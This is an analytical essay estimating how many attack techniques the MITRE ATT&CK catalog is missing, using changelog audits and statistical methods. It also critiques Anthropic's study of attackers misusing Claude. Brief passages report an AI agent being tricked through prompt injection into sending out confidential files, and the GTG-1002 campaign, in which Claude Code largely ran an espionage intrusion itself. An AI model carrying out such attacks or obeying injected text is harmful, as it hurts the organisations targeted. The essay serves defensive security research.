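The table of totals shows the net change between two versions, which can overstate or understate the amount of new behavior. The net change was much too high when PRE-ATT&CK was added. It can be too low when a merger cancels out an addition, when the editors widen an old entry, or when they file a new variant as an example under an existing technique.

Gross additions, the entries that a release lists as new, are a better starting point because a reader can examine them one by one. Since version 13, MITRE has published detailed changelogs, one for people to read and one for programs to parse. They include each new entry's description and references, which are usually enough to tell whether the behavior itself is new.

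On its own, though, the gross count can be more misleading than the net count. In 2020 it would have been about 200, while the total rose by 162 and MITRE described only one technique as new. The two numbers have been close in most releases since then, with the big exception of version 19. Versions 14, 15, 16 and 20 had no Enterprise removals, and version 17 had one.

### Version 19, entry by entry

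The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 9 techniques and 14 sub-techniques that version 19 added to the Enterprise matrix in April 2026. The total number of techniques rose by only six, and the number of sub-techniques stayed at 475, so version 19 must also have removed three techniques and 14 sub-techniques.

Most of the movement came from splitting the Defense Evasion tactic. An older technique, Impair Defenses (T1562), covered many ways to turn off or weaken security measures. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for the security company's customers, says that MITRE merged this technique and two of its sub-techniques into a new one, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). The other sub-techniques of Impair Defenses got new numbers under the Defense Impairment tactic.

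Two more sub-techniques, on clearing system logs, moved over from Indicator Removal. Positive Technologies describes a further regrouping, in which Impersonation and Email Spoofing stopped being techniques and became sub-techniques of a new one, Social Engineering. All 17 departures can be matched to entries that replaced them:

| What MITRE did | Entries removed | Entries added |
|---|---|---|
| Merged Impair Defenses and two of its sub-techniques into Disable or Modify Tools | 3 | 1 |
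| Renumbered the other sub-techniques of Impair Defenses | 10 | 10 |
| Moved two sub-techniques on clearing logs | 2 | 2 |
| Moved Impersonation and Email Spoofing under Social Engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Added entries with no predecessor | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 23 |

Of the 23 "new" entries, 15 are old ones with new ID numbers. Some have now had at least two numbers. MITRE listed Clear Windows Event Logs as new in 2020, when the editors split it from a broader technique, and listed it as new again in 2026, so adding up the changelogs would count it twice. The 2020 reorganization also created Impair Defenses, to group similar behaviors.

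A tactic's number can also stay the same while its meaning changes. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* notes that the new Stealth tactic has Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, but covers a narrower set of behaviors. A company that charts its alerts by tactic number could see TA0005 alerts fall in spring 2026 even if the attacks against it hadn't changed.

That leaves eight entries without a predecessor, and not all of them describe new behavior.

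| Entry | Kind of change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code in invisible Unicode characters | New behavior | Earliest clear report of criminal use is from April 2025 |
| Query Public AI Services | New behavior | Oldest source is from February 2024 |
| Creating fake audio, images and video | Late documentation | Oldest source is from 2022 |
| Creating fake written material | Own entry | Phishing lures are as old as phishing |
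| Generate Content | Own entry | Heading for the two entries on fake material |
| Social Engineering | Own entry | Heading for Impersonation and Email Spoofing |
| Windows Host Firewall | Own entry | Narrower version of the entry on system firewalls |
| Exploitation for Defense Impairment | Own entry | Result of dividing Defense Evasion |

Social Engineering, Windows Host Firewall and Exploitation for Defense Impairment, which Elastic lists among techniques that "didn't exist in earlier versions", are new entries for old behavior. The Social Engineering entry covers talking a help desk into resetting a password, pressing someone to approve a payment, and frightening a victim into acting quickly, and con artists were doing the last two before there were computers.

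The firewall entry covers turning off the firewall built into Windows or changing its rules. Its parent entry, on system firewalls in general, was renumbered and cites a 2022 report on leaked material from Conti, the ransomware in the 2021 case. Exploitation for Defense Impairment covers exploiting software flaws to disable or weaken security measures. It was added because the split of Defense Evasion left an older entry, now called Exploitation for Stealth, on one side and no equivalent on the other.

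The three remaining entries are harder to sort. Using invisible characters to hide malicious code is the most plausibly new of the three, but the catalog has included a related technique since 2020, in which attackers disguise file names with a character that reverses the direction of text.

Few attackers could have asked a public AI service about a target before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But if using a new tool for an old job doesn't count as new behavior, the entry for this belongs with the five that already had a place in the catalog.

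The entry on audio, images and video has the opposite problem, because it falls just outside the three-year limit but could count as new on a generous reading. Its oldest reference is a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. But the description includes altering a voice or face during a live call, which attackers may have started doing more recently.

Version 19 therefore contains between one and three new behaviors, against a net change of six and a gross count of 23.

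The matrix for industrial control systems changed in a similar way in the same release. It had held 83 techniques since version 15. In version 19 it had 79 techniques and 18 sub-techniques, according to MITRE, so the total rose by 17% in six months. Nine of the sub-techniques were old techniques that MITRE had reclassified, and five of the techniques were new headings to group them under. At most, the other nine sub-techniques described something that the catalog hadn't covered before. There is no evidence that few new attack methods appeared for two years and many appeared afterwards, though a graph of the totals would suggest it.

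### The nine additions in version 20

Version 20 is easier to audit because it removed nothing from the Enterprise matrix. Rees counts nine additions (five techniques and four sub-techniques), which matches the rise in the totals.

Two of the techniques are forms of prompt injection. Attackers using Direct Prompt Injection give the malicious text to the AI system themselves, while those using Indirect Prompt Injection plant it in something the system will read, such as an email. Another technique, which 三村 describes, uses AI agents to carry information out of an organization. All three depend on companies having connected AI systems to their own data, which few had done before 2023, so they count as new behavior by almost any definition.

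三村 also reports an entry for stealing app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around multi-factor authentication because they let a program into an account without a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Services have offered these passwords for more than a decade, so the attack could be new, or MITRE could have documented an old one late.

The fifth technique is Anti-Automation Evasion, which MITRE added under Stealth with two sub-techniques. Its name suggests that it covers ways to defeat checks meant to block bots. People have been getting past such checks for many years, but the particular methods may be recent. The last two additions are single sub-techniques under older headings. One is under Stage Capabilities, which covers putting tools or web pages where an attack can use them. The other is under Disable or Modify Tools, which replaced Impair Defenses in version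 19. Either could be a new method or a more detailed description of an old one.

A strict count for version 20 includes only the three AI entries. A generous count is eight, which includes every addition except Anti-Automation Evasion, since that entry is mainly a heading for its two sub-techniques. Both counts are higher than those for version 19, even though version 19 listed more than twice as many additions. This fits the release notes, in which MITRE describes the biggest change in version 20 as wider coverage of recent attacker activity. One of the cases it added was an AI-assisted break-in at Mexican government systems.

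### New behaviors per year

Together, the two releases give the following figures for the year to October 2026:

| | Version 19 | Version 20 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries listed as added | 23 | 9 | 32 |
| Entries with no predecessor | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Net change | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| New behavior, generous count | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| New behavior, strict count | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Thus 4 to 11 of the 17 entries without a predecessor, or roughly a quarter to two thirds, described new behavior. If the same share held in the previous four years, when the matrix grew by about 31 entries a year, then 7 to 20 new behaviors were added in each of those years. A reasonable range for the whole period is 4 to 20 a year, or from less than 1% to about 3% of the catalog, compared with total growth of 4.5%.

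The estimate for the earlier years is weaker because both releases in the sample had an unusually large number of AI entries. These are more likely than most to be new, so the share may be too high for other years. But earlier releases also covered technologies that were recent at the time. Six of the 18 additions in version 14 were for the cloud, according to Roddie-Fonseca. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) mentions additions for cloud databases, Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers, and the automated systems that build and release software.

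Other counts on the release pages also suggest that new behavior is a small part of what MITRE's staff read about. Between versions 15 and 20, the number of malicious programs and other attack tools in the Enterprise catalog rose 24%, from 677 to 842, while the number of techniques and sub-techniques rose 11%. Most of the newly listed tools presumably do things the catalog already described, though part of the difference may be because adding a tool is easier than agreeing on a new technique.

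Net growth halved in the last year. In version 19, MITRE split a tactic, renumbered entries and rebuilt the matrix for industrial control systems. That work may have left less time for new techniques, so it is also too early to say that attackers became less inventive.

The sorting depends partly on judgment. The 15 renumbered entries in version 19 are clearly not new behavior, and the six headings and narrower versions of old entries across the two releases leave little room for disagreement. The strict and generous counts differ on only seven entries: querying AI services, fake audio and video, app-specific passwords, the two sub-techniques of Anti-Automation Evasion, and the two single sub-techniques in version 20. Full descriptions of the last four would probably narrow the gap.

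Other choices would change the range. Treating direct and indirect prompt injection as one behavior lowers the strict count from four to three. New variants that MITRE filed under existing entries are in neither count, and including them would raise both by an unknown amount. Two careful people could sort the same changelogs and get counts that differ by a factor of three, but both counts would be far below the 32 additions the changelogs list.

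## Estimating how many techniques are missing

Even at 20 new behaviors a year, the top of the estimated range, ATT&CK would have to grow by only about 3% a year to keep up. The number of techniques missing at any moment also depends on how long each one takes to be added and how many are never added. Three methods, from queueing theory, ecology and linguistics, can use such counts to estimate how many are missing.

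### A queue of unlisted techniques

In 1961, the operations researcher John Little proved a rule about queues, now known as Little's law. In a stable system, the average number of things waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait. If 60 customers an hour enter a café and each stays half an hour, the café has 30 customers in it on average.

For a catalog, let *r* be the number of new techniques that attackers take up each year and *L* the mean lag in years. The number of techniques in use but not yet listed is then

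M = r × L.

If attackers take up 15 new techniques a year and ATT&CK adds each one 1.1 years later, which was about the lag for ClickFix, the catalog is missing the techniques they took up in the past 1.1 years. M is then 16.5, or about 2% of the 706 entries in version 20.

The table combines the low and high estimates of new behaviors per year with the range of lags measured for individual entries, because both inputs are uncertain.

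| New techniques per year | 8-month lag | 13-month lag | 26-month lag | 40-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 15 | 10 | 16 | 33 | 50 |
| 20 | 13 | 22 | 43 | 67 |

Each input varies by a factor of five, so the answer varies by a factor of 25, from 0.4% of the catalog to 9%.

Even the top figure could be too low, because the estimates of 4 to 20 a year cover only behavior less than about three years old at the time of release. They leave out techniques like ARP cache poisoning, an old way to reroute office network traffic, which was missing for more than five years after ATT&CK became public. A few waits that long can add more to the queue than many short ones. ARP cache poisoning added as much as about five techniques with ClickFix's lag.

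Little's law also assumes that everything in the queue eventually leaves it. If each year attackers adopt one technique that MITRE never lists, ten such techniques will be missing after ten years. A mean lag calculated only from techniques MITRE has listed will not account for them.

### Techniques that appear only once

Ecologists have a similar problem with species that nobody has caught yet. Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find (Eriksson, 2026, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*).

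One answer came out of codebreaking. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked it out during the Second World War, and Good later published it with Turing's permission, according to Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. Let *n* be the number of observations and *f₁* the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is

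missing share ≈ f₁ / n.

The reason is that if a randomly chosen observation had arrived last, it would have been a new kind only if no other observation matched it. That is true of f₁ of the n observations. The method assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging pool.

*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) labels the sentences of 83 intrusion reports from The DFIR Report with ATT&CK techniques, ignoring sub-techniques. The 2,028 labels cover 114 different techniques, 27 of which appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next label would be a technique not yet seen is therefore 27 / 2,028, or 1.3%.

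The 1.3% is the chance that the next label would be a *listed* technique that had not yet come up in these reports. It does not measure the share of attacker activity that ATT&CK lacks, because the annotators could choose only from the 211 techniques in version 17.1. An action without an entry would have received the nearest label or none.

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) gives a larger set of counts, covering all three ATT&CK domains. Version 15.1 linked 451 entries to at least one hacking group, and 147 of those to only one. The 152 groups had an average of 23.2 entries each, which makes about 3,500 pairings of a group with an entry. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 147 divided by 3,500, or about 4%. Like the previous estimate, it covers only entries that MITRE had already written.

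These samples are still useful for testing the method because the full list of techniques is known. Ryan and colleagues' sample shows that many techniques can be missing even when their combined share of use is tiny. The sample covers about 98.7% of technique use by the Good-Turing estimate, but it includes only 54% of the 211 techniques. The other 97 would together account for little more than 1% of labels.

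A single report usually describes many techniques, which complicates the estimate. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, deal with this by making the report the unit. They divide the number of techniques that appear in exactly one report by the number of reports, which gives the expected number of new techniques in the next report. For the 83 reports this is at least 27 / 83, or about one new technique for every three reports. The true figure is probably higher, because the 27 leave out techniques that appear in only one report but are mentioned there more than once. The same formula gives 147 / 152 for the group data, so the next group's profile should add about one entry that MITRE had not linked to any group before.

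Ayed and colleagues' accuracy guarantees assume that techniques occur independently of each other within a report, but in practice they often occur together. For example, Saha and colleagues found that the groups that send malicious attachments are nearly the same ones that rely on victims opening malicious files. Eriksson drops the independence assumption and extends several results to bundles of items, such as the techniques in a report, as long as there is a limit on how many kinds of item one bundle can contain.

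#### A lower bound on the number of kinds

Good-Turing gives a share. To estimate a number, ecologists often use a formula called Chao1, which also needs *f₂*, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. Writing *f₀* for the number of kinds that exist but have not appeared at all, the estimate is

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂).

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) lists 118 species that Corbet trapped once and 74 that he trapped twice. For this catch, the formula gives 118² / (2 × 74), an estimate of at least 94 species that escaped the traps.

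Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show where the formula comes from. Suppose every kind is equally common and appears in a sample λ times on average. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare random events, then f₁ / f₀ is about λ and f₂ / f₁ is about λ / 2. Eliminating λ gives the formula. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the rarest contribute little to f₁ or f₂, so the result is a minimum.

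Ryan and colleagues don't report how many techniques appeared exactly twice (f₂), but they report that 29 appeared between two and five times. So f₂ can't be more than 29, and Chao1 must give at least 27² / 58, or about 13 unseen techniques. With an invented but plausible f₂ of 12, it would give 30. In fact, 97 listed techniques didn't appear. Part of the difference may be that The DFIR Report rarely covers some kinds of activity, but Schmitz and Rahmann found in simulations that methods based on kinds that appear once also gave estimates that were too low when some kinds were far more common than others and when the sample covered only 1% to 5% of the population.

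#### What a suitable sample would look like

To measure what ATT&CK lacks, analysts would have to describe each action in their own words before opening the catalog, and give a provisional name to every kind of action that had no entry. Suppose they did this for 1,000 randomly chosen actions, with these invented results:

| Kinds of action with no entry | Times each appeared | Actions |
|---|---|---|
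| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 32 in total | | 50 |

The missing share is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. The Chao1 estimate adds at least 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 kinds that the analysts didn't see, for a total of at least 52 missing techniques. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of activity that belongs to those unseen kinds is 20 / 1,000, or 2%. If MITRE wrote entries for all 32 missing kinds in the sample, the missing share would therefore fall from 5% to about 2%.

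### How fast new techniques turn up

The third method follows the number of distinct techniques as someone reads more reports. It uses Heaps' law, which Harold Heaps described for the number of different words in a growing body of text:

D = K × R^b.

Here *D* is the number of distinct techniques, *R* the number of reports, *K* the number of techniques in the first report, and *b* an exponent between 0 and 1. If *b* is 1, every report adds as many new techniques as the first, and if *b* is close to 0, further reports add very few. As with Good-Turing, the reports should be a random sample from one unchanging pool.

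Saha and colleagues provide two points on such a curve. They searched the reports that ATT&CK cites for technique IDs and found 470 distinct ones in 122 reports. When they added reports from Malpedia, another public catalog of hacking groups and malicious software, the total rose to 658 in 650 reports. The exponent is therefore ln(658/470) / ln(650/122), or 0.20. At that rate, doubling the number of reports yields about 15% more techniques.

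If the curve continued, it would reach all 839 entries in the three ATT&CK matrices after about 2,200 reports. It would then have to flatten, whatever attackers were doing, because there would be no more IDs to find. A curve could show whether the catalog is nearly complete only if it also counted actions that have no entry, like those in the invented sample.

Points from different studies don't fit on one curve either. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) found 269 distinct entries in 150 reports, while Saha and colleagues found 470 in 122. Das and colleagues matched behaviors to entries by hand, averaging 8.5 entries per report. Saha and colleagues used a program to collect ID numbers already printed in the reports, often in a table at the end, and some of those numbers may no longer be in use.

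Eriksson shows that a single sample can be enough to estimate the exponent, as the number of kinds that appear once divided by the number of kinds that appear at all. For Ryan and colleagues' sample this is 27 / 114, or 0.24. If *q* is the size of the additional sample relative to the first, the expected number of new kinds is

D × ((1 + q)^b − 1).

Reading another 747 reports, nine times the number already read, should therefore reveal about 83 more techniques, bringing the total to 197 of the 211 available.

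This formula is meant for long-range predictions. When the second sample is no larger than the first, Eriksson favors an older method by Good and Toulmin, which alternately adds and subtracts the counts: f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄, and so on. Corbet's published counts, which run up to species trapped 15 times, give an estimate of 75 new species for another two years of trapping.

Chao1 assumes a finite number of kinds, while a curve that follows Heaps' law keeps rising, though more and more slowly. Attack techniques may not be finite in number the way butterfly species are, because an analyst can always divide them more finely. The share of activity that uses missing techniques is safer to estimate than the number of missing techniques, since it doesn't require a finite total.

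### A curating team with a fixed capacity

The Enterprise matrix grew at a nearly constant pace in the four years to October 2025. Attackers may have developed new techniques at a similarly steady pace, or the same few people at MITRE may have been able to finish only about 30 entries a year, regardless of how many techniques were waiting to be added.

Little's law underestimates the number of missing techniques when the team writes entries more slowly than attackers take up new techniques. In an invented example, attackers take up 40 techniques a year, and the team writes 30 entries a year, covering techniques in the order attackers took them up. After five years, 50 techniques are waiting, and the newest entry covers one that attackers took up 15 months earlier. An outsider who multiplies the 30 entries published each year by the 1.25-year lag would estimate about 38 missing techniques,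 a quarter below the true 50. The estimate is too high when the team is clearing a backlog, because the catalog then grows faster than attackers take up new techniques.

MITRE prioritizes common behaviors, so rare ones may wait much longer or never get an entry. The mean lag of finished entries is then too short, and the estimate of the number of missing techniques is again too low.

MITRE could correct this by publishing the dates on which it receives submissions, including those it rejects or hasn't yet reviewed. Without those dates, the best warning sign is a lag that grows from release to release. In the invented case, the lag grows by three months every year, even though the number of new entries stays the same.

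Some evidence suggests that MITRE's staff can't read everything closely. ATT&CK linked 451 entries to its 152 groups, but Saha and colleagues found 470 ID numbers in 122 of the reports it cites, which cover only 63 of those groups. They suggest that contributors don't extract every technique systematically. This evidence is indirect because the missing items are links between groups and techniques, not the entries themselves. But a team that falls behind on recording known techniques could easily be slow to recognize unknown ones.

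### Broad entries that absorb new behavior

How complete a list looks depends on its level of detail. Das and colleagues' 150 reports included all 15 tactics, 55% of the 222 techniques and only 31% of the 475 sub-techniques.

All three methods miss new behavior when an analyst files it under a broad existing entry. The new trick doesn't join the queue, count as a kind that appears once, or lift the discovery curve, so all the estimates come out too low. Before April 2025, for example, an analyst could have labeled every ClickFix attack as User Execution. Those attacks would not have raised the curve, even though ClickFix was one of the year's most successful new tricks and spread around the world.

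Splunk's *Macro-ATT&CK 2024*, a security vendor's review of five years of reporting, describes the techniques that dominate their tactics as "exceptionally broad categories". The perfect fit that Anthropic's researchers found between attackers' actions and ATT&CK may therefore reflect how broad the categories are.

One correction is to keep each action's description along with its label, so that other analysts can later sort the same actions into finer categories. Another is to count an action as a match only if someone following the entry's detection advice would have noticed it, and as missing otherwise. A ClickFix attack correctly filed under User Execution might fail that test.

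Labels that are too fine or wrong have the opposite effect. When Das and colleagues had two researchers recheck 147 of their mappings, they dropped nine and revised 25, or 23% in all. One wrong label can make a technique that never appeared look like one that appeared once. Biologists who identify microbes from DNA have the same problem, because a misread sequence looks like a new species. Chiu and Chao note that, for this reason, species that appear only once can make up more than 60% of a sample.

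If nine of Ryan and colleagues' 27 rare techniques were mistakes, the Good-Turing estimate would fall by a third, to 0.9%. The Chao1 estimate would fall by more than half, because it squares f₁. A second expert could find such mistakes by rechecking only 27 labels. Where rechecking is impossible, Chiu and Chao's method estimates the true f₁ from the numbers of kinds that appear two, three and four times, because errors affect those numbers less.

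### Attackers who avoid listed techniques

Good-Turing and Heaps' law both assume that the next attack comes from the same pool as earlier ones. But attackers can read ATT&CK too, and because security firms use it to decide what to detect, attackers have a reason to prefer methods that aren't in it. If they do, the next attack is more likely to involve an unlisted method than old reports suggest, and both estimates are too low.

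Such attackers also affect the queue. If a new entry improves detection, and better detection pushes them toward other techniques, then r rises as MITRE publishes more. Writing entries faster would shorten the lag but also add techniques to the queue.

It is unclear how common this is, but attackers don't seem to be abandoning the listed techniques in large numbers. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) tested for trends between 2018 and 2022 and found no widely used technique in decline. But the test had only five yearly figures for each technique, so it could detect only very consistent declines. It also wouldn't reveal a few careful groups that use unlisted methods against well-defended targets and familiar ones everywhere else.

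A researcher could use dated reports to test whether the pool of techniques is changing. They would forecast, from everything published before, say, 2024, how much of the activity in later reports would be of kinds not seen before, and then measure the actual amount. If the forecasts repeatedly came out too low, the pool must have been changing. To separate evasion from ordinary changes in technology, the researcher could compare targets that use ATT&CK-based detection with similar targets that don't.

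### Attacks that leave no record

All three methods miss techniques that nobody has detected, which biases their estimates downward. This includes the queue, because its lag starts at the first *known* use. Kumarasinghe, Lekssays and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Ranking for Automated Adversarial Technique Annotation in Security Text* that reports depend on the traces attackers leave, so techniques that leave none on the victim's machines, such as researching a target beforehand, may never appear in them. Of the 594 entries they examined, 109 had no reference to a report.

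Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't solve this. Saha and colleagues found 470 ID numbers in ATT&CK's sources, 626 in Malpedia's, and 658 altogether, so 438 appeared in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of a population. If the two collections were independent, Malpedia's reports would contain the same share of all techniques as they do of the 470 in ATT&CK's sources, which is 93%. The total would then be 626 / 0.93, or about 672, leaving only 14 undiscovered. But ATT&CK listed at least 181 more entries than the two collections contained. When sources miss the same techniques, they overlap more, which makes the estimate of what is missing too low.

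Sources that miss different techniques would help more. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compares 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023. Firms that manage security for clients or investigate break-ins reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated monitoring or public information. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also created the Sightings Ecosystem, a repository where organizations can anonymously share the techniques they detect. It could capture attacks that never reach a published report, but not attacks that the organizations miss.

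Staged attacks could fill part of that gap, because testers know what they did and can measure how often defenders record each technique. If defenders record a technique one time in five, each recorded use should count as five. This correction works only for techniques that testers know about and that defenders record at least occasionally.

Repeated coverage of one attack creates another downward bias. If two firms write about the same break-in, a technique that was used once appears twice in the data, and f₁ falls. To correct for this, Rahman and colleagues merged reports that shared a group or malware and were published within two months of each other. In random checks of pairs with a shared group or malware, 95% of those published up to a month apart described the same incident, as did 85% of those one to two months apart, but only 15% of those two to three months apart. Merging accounts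 for most of the drop from 920 reports to 667.

Most of these problems lead to underestimates of how many techniques are missing. The estimate of about 16 techniques from the queue is therefore better treated as low than as a midpoint, although labeling errors and cleared backlogs can make it too high. The published counts can't provide a better estimate, because nearly all of them include only what already has an entry.

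### The number missing and the harm it does

Suppose a catalog lacks 16 techniques, each making up 0.01% of attacker activity. Together they account for 0.16% of activity. If one of them grows to 5%, the missing share rises to 5.15%, but the number of missing techniques is still 16. ClickFix was missing for more than a year, and it mattered more than dozens of obscure techniques could have.

The missing share is closer to what defenders care about, but it still gives every action equal weight. Rahman and colleagues' reports mention an average of about 15 techniques each. If 2% of actions, scattered at random, had no entry, about a quarter of 15-step attacks would include at least one unlisted step (1 − 0.98^15). Nearly all of those attacks would also include 13 or 14 listed steps at which defenders could catch the intruder. For example, a ClickFix victim's computer still has to run the malicious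 software, which then has to contact the attackers, and the catalog already described both steps.

The harm an unlisted technique does therefore depends on where it comes in the attack. It may do little harm if a later, listed step sets off an alarm in time. Short attacks have fewer steps that could do so. Someone who tricks a company's AI agent into sending out confidential files may need only two techniques, prompt injection and the use of the agent itself, and neither had its own entry before October 2026.

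Defenses can also stop techniques that are missing from the catalog. A rule that blocks all unapproved programs, for example, will stop many kinds of attack that nobody has named. A listed technique can still do great damage where nobody has acted on the entry.

To estimate harm, researchers would need to know what each incident cost, which step made the loss possible, and whether the defenders had any other way to stop it. They could then replace the Good-Turing count with the share of all financial losses that came from incidents whose decisive technique appeared only once. This measure would be less stable than a count of techniques, because one very expensive break-in could change it completely.

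## Checking the catalog against recorded attacks

Another way to look for gaps is to check which actions in a large set of real attacks have no entry in the catalog. Anthropic's June 2026 study did this for 832 banned accounts, although its main purpose was to compare attackers.

For each account, Guru and colleagues wrote a summary of what the user had done with Claude. They picked out the tactics, techniques and procedures in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 different entries. Some of those entries came from the Mobile matrix, so the accounts used fewer than 70% of the 691 Enterprise entries.

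That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. These figures are close, so an observation is probably one technique credited to one account, however often the user repeated it. If so, a user who tried 500 stolen passwords counts the same as one who tried five.

The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) used, nearly all of them to write malicious software. Disguising files or code came next, at 64.7%. Only 6.5% of accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and attacks on cloud systems and containers were also rare. Anthropic sees only what people ask its models to do, so any step that an attacker carried out by hand, or with another company's model, would not be in the data.

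In more than half of the accounts (54.9%), attackers used Impair Defenses, a technique that MITRE had broken up in version 19, five weeks before the study came out.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

Every observation fitted an existing category. As a rule of thumb, when something never appears in *n* independent observations, its true share is below about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. If these observations were independent, the share missing from the catalog would be below 0.02%. Observations from the same account tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to count accounts, but even then fewer than 0.4% of accounts would do anything that the catalog lacked.

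Those figures are hard to believe, because in version 19 MITRE added an entry, Query Public AI Services, for something these users were doing. Everyone in the study used a public AI model, and some used it for reconnaissance. Version 18 had no such entry, so the researchers presumably filed this activity under a broader one. It is debatable whether version 18 had a gap or was only less detailed. Either way, the study would have reported a perfect fit before and after MITRE added the entry, so it could not have shown that anyone needed it.

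The method makes a good fit likely because the researchers looked for tactics, techniques and procedures, which are ATT&CK's own units. An analyst with hundreds of headings can nearly always find one that is close enough. The researchers don't report how many matches were poor. In the same study, they describe building ways to detect patterns that "don't map cleanly to MITRE", such as an AI agent carrying out many steps on its own. The perfect fit therefore covers the separate steps of an attack but not the behavior that worried the researchers most.

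Anthropic could make the result more informative by publishing how many accounts it left out for lack of detail, and why. An account might be hard to map because the records had little detail or because the user was doing something unfamiliar, and only the second would suggest a gap in the catalog.

People find gaps in the catalog more easily when they start from a technology than from the catalog itself. MITRE's program for the 2025 ATT&CKcon conference has two examples. Neal Humphrey of Seraphic Security argued that ATT&CK has no platform for attacks inside a web browser, such as the abuse of browser extensions. Muhammad Shoaib and Wajih Ul Hassan of the University of Virginia tested 25 attacks on virtual-reality headsets and proposed new techniques, including one for manipulating what the wearer perceives.

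Both examples have weaknesses. Humphrey's company sells browser security, and both projects relied at least partly on staged attacks, which MITRE's admission rule excludes. But the examples show that people looking for missing techniques can find candidates when they aren't limited to existing headings.

### The November 2025 campaign

The best reason to think the catalog lacked something important is the study's highest-scoring case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, to freely available hacking tools. VentureBeat reports that the group attacked 30 targets around the world and that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth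 of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes Claude exploiting vulnerabilities, stealing credentials and making tactical decisions, with human input at only a few key moments.

The campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and by those counts it resembled dozens of medium-risk accounts. The number of techniques is also a poor indicator of skill. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

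Changes over time also suggest that a list of techniques misses part of the danger. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common ones hardly changed. Activity shifted modestly toward work inside victims' networks, with account discovery up 8.9% and phishing down 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

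The claim that orchestration, in which an AI agent chains steps together, distinguishes the most dangerous attackers rests mainly on this one group. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so access to an agent was common. A better test would be to rate how independently the AI worked in each of the 832 cases, then check whether that rating predicted the damage done, not just the risk score.

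The specific techniques were also more informative than one would expect from the count. Remote logins, web shells (hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server) and the theft of stored passwords were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

### Whether orchestration is a technique

Orchestration may not belong in the matrix, even if it makes attacks more dangerous, because deciding what to do next serves every tactic's goal. ATT&CK also has no entry for people doing this work, for example by following a manual, as the 2021 attackers seem to have done.

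ATT&CK already has entries called Automated Collection and Automated Exfiltration, so automation can be part of what defines a technique. An editor could treat an attack run by an AI agent in a similar way. But those two entries each serve one goal, while an entry for orchestration would have to be listed under almost every goal in the matrix. Guru and colleagues ask for "new cross-cutting categories", which would avoid this problem.

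MITRE's editors also consider how defenders would detect and stop a behavior, which for AI agents depends on who the defender is. An AI developer can watch an agent plan and carry out a series of steps, while the victim normally sees only the steps. A remote login looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a program initiated it.

A series of break-ins in Mexico shows how little victims may see. The security company Check Point (2026) describes how one person broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, using commercial AI to do the exploitation. Investigators at another company, Gambit, learned this only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. An entry for orchestration would therefore be more useful to Anthropic than to the agencies. It would also be hard to support with ordinary incident reports, which rely on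 evidence from victims' machines.

Analysts can already record the order of an attacker's steps outside the matrix with Attack Flow, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that provides a format for diagrams of how one step leads to another. They can spend hours working out such a sequence from a report. At ATT&CKcon, David Johnson of the software company Feedly presented a program that uses a language model to draft the diagrams. A diagram of the GTG-1002 campaign could show the order of its steps, but it would need an extra label to show whether a person or an AI agent chose each one.

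Combinations of techniques contain information that single entries lack. In 667 reports on attacks, Rahman and colleagues found 425 statistically significant pairs of techniques, such as stopping a system's services and disabling its recovery functions. Just over half of the pairs (228) appeared again in 125 later reports. The pairs show which techniques attackers combine, but not who or what directed the attack.

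Neither of MITRE's 2026 releases appears to have added an entry for autonomous operation. None of the eight entries in version 19 that lack a predecessor covers it. But MITRE recorded the GTG-1002 operation in version 19 as a campaign, a page that describes one attack or a series of related ones. Hermes Codex, a security reference site, gives the page's title as "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". In June, five weeks after that release, Anthropic was still discussing with MITRE how to represent autonomous operation.

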